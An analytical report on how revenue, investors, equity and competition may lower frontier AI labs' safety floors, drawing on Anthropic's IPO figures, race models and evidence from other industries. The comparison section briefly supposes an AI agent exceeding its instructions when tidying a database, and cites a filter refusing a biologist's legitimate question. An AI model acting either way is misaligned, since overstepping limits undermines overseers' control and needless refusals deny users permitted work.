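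The dispute over what counts as safety research also matters in Gan's model. Gan considers a regulator that must choose fixed shares before it knows how safety research works. If safety research turns out to speed up capabilities too, and customers can use all the released computing power, the chosen shares can leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would. Learning in advance whether safety research speeds up capabilities would eliminate that worst-case loss, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

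Gan's inputs come from the same illustrative scenario as the race model, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also has no prices. It measures lost service to customers and assumes the regulator's choices do not change how many chips the lab has during the period. A real lab that served its customers less would also lose revenue, which it might need for its next order of chips. If it cut capability research instead, it could fall behind its rivals. More safety research would have to take computing power from these two uses, and without a regulator, a lab has a commercial reason to protect both.

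## How could dependence on revenue lower a company's safety floor?

The revenue that pays for safety research also makes it more expensive to delay a model's release. When a lab that depends on sales holds back a model, it loses income while its bills continue, and its suppliers, shareholders and staff may lose money too. Anthropic's prospectus and the later amendments give figures for much of this. OpenAI has disclosed far less. Its filing for a share sale is confidential, and Altman has said the sale will not happen this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

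### Sales that depend on the next model

Anthropic charges mainly for use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, so its income falls as soon as customers use Claude less. Customers can also leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). A lab in this position needs its newest model to keep up with its rivals' newest.

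Anthropic's weak third quarter, which Zvi blamed mainly on disappointing models, offers some evidence that dependence on revenue could lower a company's safety floor. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion to about $17 billion, so growth was 47% rather than the 45% first reported. Zvi expected growth to pick up because of Opus 5.5, but he also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

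An upper bound on the price of delay follows from the growth rate. Suppose revenue grows 45% a quarter, all of that growth comes from new models, and the whole schedule of releases slips by six weeks, or 6/13 of a quarter. At any later date, revenue is then what it would otherwise have been six weeks earlier:

1.45^(−6/13) = 0.84

Revenue is therefore 16% lower for as long as the growth lasts, and the later figure of 47% gives the same result to the nearest percentage point. A quarter that would have brought in $25 billion brings in about $21 billion. The loss depends heavily on how fast the company is growing:

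| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue lost at each later date after a six-week delay |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 4% |
| **45%** | 16% |
| **Nearly 150%, as in the second quarter of 2026** | About 34% |

At 45%, each extra week of testing costs up to 3% of later revenue. The hypothetical lab that cut its outside weapons test from four weeks to one would avoid losing about 8% of that revenue.

The true loss is probably much smaller. Anthropic says that customers want more computing power than it can supply, so some of its growth must come from new chips rather than new models. A late start to training also may not delay a release by as much. If Lifland is right that Anthropic's six-week training delay sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, and releases slip by the same two or three days, the loss is about 1%. However, the calculation assumes that revenue stays flat during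 the delay, when it could fall if customers switch to a rival.

### Computing power that Anthropic must pay for anyway

Estimates of how much Anthropic has promised to spend on computing power range from about $450 billion to $901 billion. They differ mostly because they count different things and Anthropic left the total blank when it first published its prospectus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares a Reuters estimate from an earlier draft with one by MarketWatch from the day of the public filing. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) summarises a third estimate, by Fortune. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) report the later totals, which come from Anthropic's own amendments.

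| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| **About $450 billion** | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years |
| **At least $518 billion** | Expected spending over a decade, from a confidential draft |
| **$542–567 billion** | $417 billion of agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| **About $800 billion** | Outsiders' sums of separate deals, including some spending that is only possible |
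| **$895.4 billion** | Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, in the amendment of 2 November |
| **$900.9 billion** | The same obligations, in the amendment of 10 November |

The last figure is the best one for fixed obligations. It excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic may pay under arrangements with no fixed amount. Including those payments would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

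For a company deciding whether to pause, the timing of the payments matters more than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. At its third-quarter rate, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion. Its sales therefore have to grow to cover the next year's obligations, even before it pays its staff. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth than expected could strain its finances and make it more likely to default.

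A six-week share of the next year's bill is about $8 billion. Anthropic must pay much of it whether or not it uses the chips. According to figures that Zvi quotes, its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require $252 billion "regardless of actual usage". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is ready in December 2026. The postponed training run is due to start a month later.

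A lab can still earn money from its chips while training is paused. Anthropic runs its computing power as a single pool, so it could use chips meant for training to serve customers who are waiting for capacity. Fixed bills therefore put little pressure on a lab to resume training while demand for its existing models is strong, but much more if those models are losing customers, because only a new release can then bring in the money. Pausing service of models already on sale would be harder still, because the lab would lose the income and still have to pay the bills.

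At least one of Anthropic's financing agreements also penalises weak sales. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic can pay the chip designer Broadcom up to $42 billion of its equipment rent in notes, a form of debt, at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, which would add almost $1.7 billion a year if it had issued all the notes. The holder could then exchange the notes for shares at 85% of the market price, so $42 billion of debt would buy shares worth about $49 billion. Whether a safety delay could trigger the penalty depends on how far Anthropic's revenue is above the required level.

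OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, show a heavier dependence on outside money. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion. About 81% of what OpenAI spent on delivering its products went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. A lab whose costs exceed its revenue by this much has to persuade investors to keep funding it, which may be harder when it has nothing new to show them.

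### Shareholders who have paid for growth

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company was worth about $2 trillion on the first day, roughly 30 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so investors are paying mostly for future growth. If a delay reduced expected revenue by 16% and the share price fell in proportion, they would lose about $320 billion. Investors did not react that way to the actual training delay, since the shares rose on the day of Amodei's second essay.

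The new shareholders cannot vote the management out, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust together control the board. By law, Anthropic must also weigh the interests of other people its conduct affects. But a low share price would still hurt the company, because it would have to sell more shares to raise the same money, and the shares it uses to recruit and keep staff would be worth less.

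Some of Anthropic's large investors are also its suppliers. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the public one, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If Anthropic grew more slowly, these companies could lose money on their shares and sell fewer chips or cloud services. Their influence comes mainly from their role as suppliers rather than their votes, because Anthropic cannot train or serve a model without companies like them. Alphabet's interest is less clear, because its subsidiary Google competes with Anthropic and could gain customers if Claude fell behind.

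Going public may add one commercial pressure on a lab, but it could also relieve another by making the lab less dependent on its suppliers. Anthropic says the money from the share sale may give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding.

### Employees who own part of the company

The people who test models or decide whether to release them usually own shares or options. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Most existing shareholders must keep much of the rest for up to 180 days, which runs into May 2027, and the founders must keep theirs for up to a year. Many of the staff who help decide in January whether the postponed training run can start will therefore own shares they cannot yet sell.

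An employee who held $5 million in shares and sold a tenth of them would still lose $720,000 if the price then fell by 16%. Someone who plans to give the money away has a similar interest in a high price, and Zvi notes that employees have pledged shares to charity. But an employee who is already rich can more easily afford to object or resign.

Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back any such equity, and the company dropped the terms. The episode is good evidence that equity can keep former staff quiet, but it does not show that OpenAI released a model it would otherwise have held back.

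### Rewarding what a company can measure

Most of these pressures reward results that a company can measure, such as sales, launch dates and the share price. Economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why this can harm work that nobody can measure. In their model, an employee divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. If the tasks compete for the same time, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has less reason to encourage curiosity. When the unmeasured task is essential, the employer may do best to pay a fixed salary, even though it could easily reward the measured task.

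Suppose a manager divides a 40-hour week between launching a product and looking for rare dangers. She values her first hour of safety work at nearly $400, the tenth at $200 and the twentieth at nothing. If she earns a fixed salary, she spends 20 hours on safety. If the company also pays her a bonus of $200 for each hour's progress towards the launch, she spends only 10, even though her values haven't changed and nobody has told her to care less about safety.

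A company can see its revenue every day, but its protection against catastrophe is very hard to measure. A lab with a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year has a 90% chance of getting through a decade without one. If it lowers its safety floor and the yearly chance doubles, it still has an 82% chance. The board could infer very little from ten years without a disaster about which floor the lab had.

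Anthropic's prospectus says that the company regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and commercial incentives can easily influence such calls. Suppose a lab will release a model only if the chance of a serious accident is below 5%, and its experts' estimates range from 2% to 8%. A manager who wants to launch can rely on the lower estimates, which would lower the lab's safety floor without changing its written framework.

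The same problem could arise within safety work. A company can reward safety research because it can count papers, researchers and computing power. If it rewards research but nobody measures how strictly it applies its safeguards, its staff may produce more research and pay less attention to the safety floor.

Unlike a sales bonus, shares would lose their value in a catastrophe. Their owner therefore has some financial reason to prevent one, but only up to the value of the shares, however much other people would lose. Anthropic has also given the power to choose most of its directors to trustees who are meant to be "financially disinterested".

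### How good would the extra research have to be?

Suppose a lab lowers its floor, earns more, and spends part of the extra money on safety research. Whether it ends up safer depends on two numbers. Let *m* be the factor by which the looser floor multiplies the hazard, and *f* the fraction of the hazard that remains after the extra research. The lab breaks even if

*m* × *f* = 1

If the lower safety floor doubles the hazard, the research has to halve it to bring it back to its original level. This is only an illustration, and nobody has measured either number for a real lab.

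A lab that earns an extra $10 billion and spends 5% of it on safety has $500 million for the research. The result depends on how much it costs to halve the hazard:

| Cost of halving the hazard | Hazard after the looser floor and the research |
|---|---|
| **$250 million** | 50% lower than at the start |
| **$500 million** | The same as at the start |
| **$1 billion** | 41% higher |
| **$2 billion** | 68% higher |

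At $2 billion, the lab would have to spend 20% of the extra revenue to break even. If it spent only 5%, it would break even only if the change raised the hazard by 19% or less.

The test should count only the revenue that the looser floor brings in. If the lab would have earned $8 billion of the $10 billion anyway, the change pays for just $100 million of research. Crediting the lab's whole safety budget to the change would make it look much better than it is.

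Gan's race model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough idea of how hard it is to halve a hazard by spending more on safety. In the model, half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% makes researchers learn only 21% faster. The additional learning alone would take about 39 months to halve the remaining hazard, more than twice as long as the 18-month takeoff. These figures rest on assumptions rather than findings, and a single breakthrough could do much better. But any research takes time to produce results, while a looser safety floor adds danger immediately.

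Sharing the research can make the trade much more favourable. Suppose three labs each contribute one unit of hazard, and one of them doubles its own by lowering its floor, raising the industry's total from three units to four. If the research protects only the lab that paid for it, it must halve that lab's hazard to bring the total back to three. If all three labs use it, it only needs to cut each lab's hazard by a quarter, because 4 × 0.75 = 3.

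This advantage disappears if the rivals lower their floors as well, as they do in a race to the bottom. The total then rises to six units, and even research that everyone uses must halve the hazard to offset the increase. A lab that publishes its safety methods may therefore do more good than harm by lowering its own floor, but only if its rivals do not follow.

The argument also works only for research that rivals can use. A general training method may transfer easily, but a filter built around one company's models may not. Revenue can also discourage sharing, since a safety technique that attracts customers is worth more to a lab if its competitors don't have it.

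### Why better safety research can speed up the race

Even successful safety research may reduce the danger by less than expected, because labs can respond by moving faster. Gan tests this by giving every lab a larger share of computing power for safety research and letting the labs choose again how much to spend on capability research. The last column, calculated from Gan's formulas, shows what the danger would be if the labs had kept their original pace.

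| Share for safety research | Share for capability research | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if capability research had stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| **10%** | 59% | 68% | 65% |
| **25%** | 75% | 54% | 46% |

The labs become safer overall, but they give back about a quarter of the improvement by racing harder.

Something similar happens if safety research becomes more productive without using more computing power. If a month of safety research yields 25% more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63% when the labs keep their original pace. But the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the probability falls only to 66%. In the cases Gan tests with more productive research, this response cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in probability.

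The reason is that a racing lab will accept a month of delay only if the month is worth at least 8.3%. Better safety research leaves less danger for another month of waiting to remove, so at the old pace the month is worth slightly less than that. The commercial prize for arriving early is as large as before, so the labs speed up until a month of delay is again worth 8.3%.

Less productive safety research does not make the labs careful either. If the research yields a quarter less knowledge than in the baseline, waiting teaches the labs too little, so they race as fast as the model allows and the probability of catastrophe rises to 89%. The offset therefore reduces the benefit to expect from safety research but does not justify doing less of it.

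Gan's model holds precautions fixed and lets labs choose only their speed, so it does not show a safety floor falling. A real lab could also respond to models that seem safer by accepting shorter tests or weaker safeguards. In the break-even test, if these looser precautions cancelled 30% of the improvement, research would have to cut the hazard by about 71%, rather than half, to compensate.

Leaving out revenue also distorts the result. In the bottom row of the table, safety and capability research together use all the labs' computing power, leaving none for customers. A lab that depended on revenue would have to reserve some computing power for customers, which would limit how much it could speed up research. Dependence on revenue can therefore slow research while hurrying releases.

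### Can a profitable lab afford to wait?

Amodei argues that commercial success makes Anthropic better able to resist these pressures. On the first day of trading, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's AI systems are safe. He said that its stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

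A lab that is short of cash may be more reckless. In an example with invented numbers, two labs have the same model, and each lab will be worth $10 billion if it survives. Releasing the model immediately carries a 20% chance of an accident that ruins the company. Six more weeks of work would reduce that chance to 2% and cost $500 million. For a lab with plenty of money, waiting is worth $9.3 billion and releasing now is worth $8 billion, so it waits. The other lab will run out of money within a month, before the work is finished. Waiting is therefore worth nothing to its owners, and they release the model. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The owners keep the winnings if the gamble succeeds, and lose little more than they would have lost anyway if it fails.

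Anthropic is a long way from that position. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and it expected about $79 billion from the public share sale. Together, these would cover its fixed obligations, excluding salaries, for a little over two years without any revenue, if payments fall evenly within each period. The company can therefore afford a six-week delay. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million is also less worrying than it looks. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to about $5 billion of computing power rented for short periods, which Anthropic should be able to cut back more easily than its long contracts.

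OpenAI's conduct is weak evidence against the idea that losses make a lab careless. It lost $20.9 billion on its operations in 2025, yet in September 2026 it paused more of its work than Anthropic had in August, and it shelved a model it was about to sell. But the two companies faced different incidents, and OpenAI could still raise money from investors, so its losses had not made it desperate.

Money also stops protecting a lab once the lab has committed it to someone else. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, it would take in about $288 billion. With its cash and the proceeds of the share sale, it would have roughly $500 billion, leaving $48 billion after it met $452 billion of fixed obligations. Partner fees and marketing alone would exceed that remainder, at $55 billion, if they continued to take about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, as they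 did in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic can therefore wait weeks or months, but without new funding it could not afford several years without growth. Some safeguards it recommends for the most dangerous models, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, could take that long to build.

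## What have competition and profit done to safety in other industries?

Frontier AI has too few companies and too few serious accidents to measure how competition or profit affects its safety, and there is no lab without rivals to compare them with. Economists have measured these effects in older industries, with mixed results. More profitable airlines had fewer accidents, and US nuclear plants did not become more dangerous, by the available measures, after independent companies bought them. But vehicle inspectors with more competitors passed more cars that should have failed, and credit ratings seem to have become less accurate when a third agency grew.

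### Profitable airlines had fewer accidents

An airline that is short of money can postpone maintenance or train its pilots less, and its passengers may not notice for years. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the operating margins (the share of revenue left after operating expenses) of 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their accident rates a year later. It adjusted for factors such as flight length, foreign routes and the general improvement in aviation safety.

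Rose found that when an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was 7.4% lower. At the accident rates of 1981–86, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link was stronger and statistically clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it is unlikely to exist only because well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

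The main weakness is that accidents are rare. The sample averages imply that Rose's data included nearly 1,000 accidents, but the basic estimate still fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The estimated effect for the smallest airlines was two to three times the overall figure, while the six largest showed no clear effect. Reports of less serious incidents followed a similar pattern among small and medium-sized airlines, but at the largest, higher profits went with more reports. Airlines may differ, however, in how fully they report incidents.

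Later research suggests that higher profits don't always make airlines safer. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit target, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Accidents were therefore most likely at airlines close to their targets, perhaps because a small saving on safety could decide whether they met them. A listed AI company about to narrowly miss a quarterly target could be similarly tempted to cut spending on safety.

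Neither result measures competition. Accident risk did not rise in Rose's data after the US government deregulated airlines in 1978, but Rose takes no position on whether deregulation was a good idea. The findings also concern profit rather than revenue, and a lab can have high revenue without making a profit. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was about 160% of its revenue, far outside the normal range for an airline.

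### Nuclear plants under new owners

Around 2000, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, whereas the buyers had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected every reactor. After they were sold, the reactors became safer and generated more electricity.

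On a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reports declines in unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The likely reason is that a working reactor was very profitable. It cost much less to run than the fossil fuel plants it competed with, so its owner lost a lot of money whenever a safety problem shut it down.

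Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods in earlier research. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, and no significant effect when they left out 2008 and 2009. The evidence that the sales did no measurable harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made reactors safer.

Nobody could measure the risk of a catastrophic accident, the danger that matters most. Hausman assumes that a plant with fewer small failures is also less likely to have a disaster. He warns that the result depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants. The result may also not hold for a plant that is about to close, because an owner who expects no future profits has less reason to pay for repairs.

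### Inspectors whose customers wanted to pass

New York State licenses private garages to test cars for excess pollution. Drivers want their cars to pass, and a garage wants to keep their repair business, which is worth far more than the test fee. The state fixes the fee, so garages cannot attract drivers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year.

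A study of 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for differences between cars and neighbourhoods. Only 7% of cars failed, so even the smaller figure means that garages with one more competitor nearby pass about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise fail.

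The researchers did not observe cheating directly, and garages do not choose their locations at random. But several comparisons support their interpretation that competition made inspectors more lenient. Nearby competitors had no such effect at the 442 sites that tested only their owners' vehicles. Competition had a larger effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate, and little effect on luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, became more lenient under competition than established ones did.

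The garages did this even though the state monitored them. In 2010, it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, at least one for every garage, and revoked or suspended 175 licences.

Similarly, Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports that carmakers cheated more on emissions when competition was fiercer.

### A third credit rating agency

A credit rating tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The borrower usually pays for the rating, so the agency's customer wants a high grade while investors want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business. Fitch, a third agency, issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in a typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

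*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which the credit rating agency Fitch grew at different rates. Where Fitch's market share was larger, its two older rivals, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less informative about a bond's value. Standard & Poor's ratings also predicted default less well. In one version of the analysis, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

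Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that a credit rating agency stays honest to protect its future profits. Competition reduces those profits, so a good reputation is worth less. If they are right, the high profits that make an industry look uncompetitive can also support its standards.

The weakness is that another feature of an industry could have both attracted Fitch and changed the ratings. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out, partly by predicting Fitch's growth from its market shares in 1995. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) contrasts the view that competition for paying borrowers inflates ratings with economists' opposing argument that agencies will not sacrifice their reputations.

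Evidence from other kinds of rating is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports a weaker tendency to inflate government ratings under competition, though a stronger one might have been expected. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which insurance ratings improved when a second agency began competing with the only existing one. They also cite a positive effect of competition among stock analysts, who learn much sooner than credit rating agencies do whether they were right, and who are paid by investors rather than the companies they assess.

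### Four conditions that separate the cases

Four differences between these industries could explain the results, but there are too few industries to prove that these are the differences that matter or to measure how much each contributes.

| | Airlines | Nuclear plants | Emissions tests | Credit ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do customers bear the harm?** | Yes | Mostly people nearby do | No, the public does | No, investors do |
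| **Can people see failures and trace them to the firm?** | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes, but often years later |
| **Does a regulator enforce a minimum?** | Yes | Yes, and it can close a plant | Yes, but many breaches escape | Not for accuracy |
| **Does one firm's accident hurt its rivals?** | If people stop flying | Yes | Hardly | If investors distrust every agency |

Ordinary AI failures harm a lab's own customers, which gives the lab a reason to prevent them. The airline industry suggests that this incentive has limits even when customers' lives are at stake. Savage observes that safety "rarely figures into overt inter-firm rivalry" among airlines and blames market failures.

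Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers of the company responsible, and some customers would benefit from weaker precautions. When a strict filter blocks a biologist's legitimate question, the product has failed its user, much as a car can fail its driver, and the biologist may prefer a more lenient lab.

**Whether people can see and trace failures.** Customers often discover ordinary AI failures quickly, and Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Small failures can also give warning of large ones, which is why Blandford and May argue that the nuclear industry should study minor incidents and near-accidents. The break-ins of summer 2026 led AI labs to pause some training.

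Rare catastrophes provide much less to learn from. Rose needed decades of accident data to detect a modest effect, and no AI lab could build up a similar record of disasters. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity cannot learn from a catastrophe it never recovers from. Even if an attacker used an AI model to cause a smaller disaster, investigators might not find out which model it was.

Hausman's assumption that small failures indicate the risk of large ones fits some AI dangers better than others. An agent that exceeds its instructions when tidying a database might also exceed them in a more dangerous task, so customers who demand reliability could reduce both risks. But a model that helps someone make a weapon may be working exactly as that user wants, so its record of satisfying customers would be no guide to that danger.

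Competition's effect on safety may depend on whether a regulator enforces a minimum standard. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that US reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. This correlation persisted after the analysis allowed for many other differences, but it does not prove that the reviews made the reactors safer. New York's garages also had a legal minimum, but competition still weakened the tests because the garages applied the standard themselves and the state missed many breaches.

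Frontier AI is closer to the garages on this point. Labs still largely decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release, although some governments now require written safety frameworks.

**One firm's accident can hurt its whole industry.** After the Fukushima accident in 2011, several governments quickly turned against nuclear power, including reactors whose owners had nothing to do with the accident. But the effect of such accidents is easy to exaggerate. According to an article summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, 40% of the US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when the industry already had economic problems.

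A catastrophe at one AI lab would probably hurt the others too, which gives labs a reason to watch one another. But each lab still has too little reason to be careful, because it ignores the risk it imposes on others (the hazard externality in Gan's model).

An ordinary failure is different if customers respond by moving to a rival. The lab responsible then loses business to its competitors, so competition gives labs a reason to be careful.

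### Which industry does frontier AI resemble?

For ordinary product failures, frontier AI most resembles the airlines, because customers suffer the harm and usually know which company caused it. They often find out sooner than passengers would. Competition alone should not make these failures more common. A company short of money is the greater danger, though Rose's evidence for this is strongest among smaller airlines. AI companies also have no equivalent of the aviation regulator to limit how far they can cut back on safety.

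For rare catastrophes, a lab's incentives look more like those in emissions testing. A lab judges its own models much as a garage judges a customer's car, and it can gain business by being lenient while strangers bear the harm. The behaviour of New York's new garages is a warning about the industry's minimum safety standards, because a lab trying to break into the market may have the most to gain from weaker safeguards. The possible losses are much larger than in emissions testing, closer to those of a nuclear accident, but AI has no regulator as strong as the nuclear industry's.

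The comparison may overstate the pressure on labs, because New York's garages could not compete on price and had little to offer except a pass, whereas a lab can win customers with a cheaper or more capable model and keep its safeguards. But stricter safeguards can still slow a lab down, and a rival that skips them may release a more capable model first.

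## Which rules could stop competition from lowering safety standards?

A legal minimum does little if the state misses most violations, as with New York's garages. Frontier labs are governed by a mix of company structures, voluntary agreements and new laws. Each should be judged by whether it changes what a lab gains from rushing or from lowering its minimum safety standards.

### Who can stop a release at Anthropic?

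Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must weigh other interests against those of its shareholders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for this reason. The status gives directors a legal defense for holding back a model, but it does not require them to do so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so the people at risk from a release cannot.

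Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make restraint more likely. The company says the trustees hold no shares and receive none of the profits, so they would lose no money from a delayed launch. The trust elects and can remove four of the seven directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reports that it can also stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive. To stop a release, they would normally have to persuade their directors or replace them. They can veto Risk Reports that rely on rivals' models already being dangerous, but the board can rewrite the policy that gives them this veto.

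Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many shares the company sells to the public. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If they cannot form a majority, Popular AI reports, the special share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Investors would therefore decide the outcome when the founders are split.

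| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| **Four of the seven board seats** | The trust |
| **The other three seats, and shareholder resolutions** | Normally a majority of the founders |
| **Dismissing the chief executive** | The board |
| **Training and releasing a model** | Management, under the board's supervision |

The trust's majority also depends on filling its four seats. In October 2026, one had been empty since May, according to the forum writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. The trust's directors could outvote him four to three only if the empty seat were filled.

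Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that carry votes only on certain matters, and each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. Before the share sale, the company's certificate of incorporation gave shareholders no way to override the trust, but loops suspected that the trust agreement, which had not yet been published, did.

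The balance of control will shift once most of the founders have left and their special share lapses. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors they elect in any year. Zvi expects the trust to run the company from then on, but sees the trust, whose chair comes from global health, as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

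### OpenAI's foundation

Under OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and a safety committee of its board can halt a release. That is a more direct power than Anthropic's trust has. But the foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares, so it gains financially from a successful launch, and the two boards initially had nearly the same members.

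An earlier version of this structure failed in November 2023, after the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable shares, pressed for his return. He was back in five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without the people who supplied its money, chips and labour.

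Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The legal structures differ, but if Anthropic's trust ever replaced directors to stop a launch, it would also face employees who own shares and suppliers who have invested in the company.

Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's foundation is publicly known to have blocked a profitable release that the chief executive wanted. Management announced the delays of 2026, though the trust or the foundation may have pressed for some of them in private. A chief executive who expects a veto may also never ask for approval.

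### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can protect itself from losing ground by promising restraint on the condition that its rivals show it too. Such a promise can also change a rival's incentives, because lab B gains less from cutting its safeguards if it knows that lab A will then be free to cut its own. This works only if A can see what B does, and labs often can't see what their rivals are doing.

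*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives reason to doubt that labs would keep voluntary pledges to limit their speed. At the slow pace that is best for the labs jointly, the benefit of another month of delay is far smaller than a racing lab would require to wait, so each lab would gain by breaking the pledge. However, the labs in this model cannot punish a breach. When firms can do so, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, their restraint sometimes lasts, provided that they cannot hide progress for too long.

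Shared tests would make it easier to compare companies' conduct. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models because they feared regulators. Companies could also exchange reports of incidents and near misses, pool computing power for tests, and agree to stop when a model shows a dangerous capability.

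### When a joint pause looks like a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price fixing, outright and weigh the benefits of most others against their harms under the rule of reason. Felstead argues that a joint pause could be the most useful safety agreement open to the labs, but a court could easily read it as an agreement to restrict output, one of the things the Act was meant to prevent.

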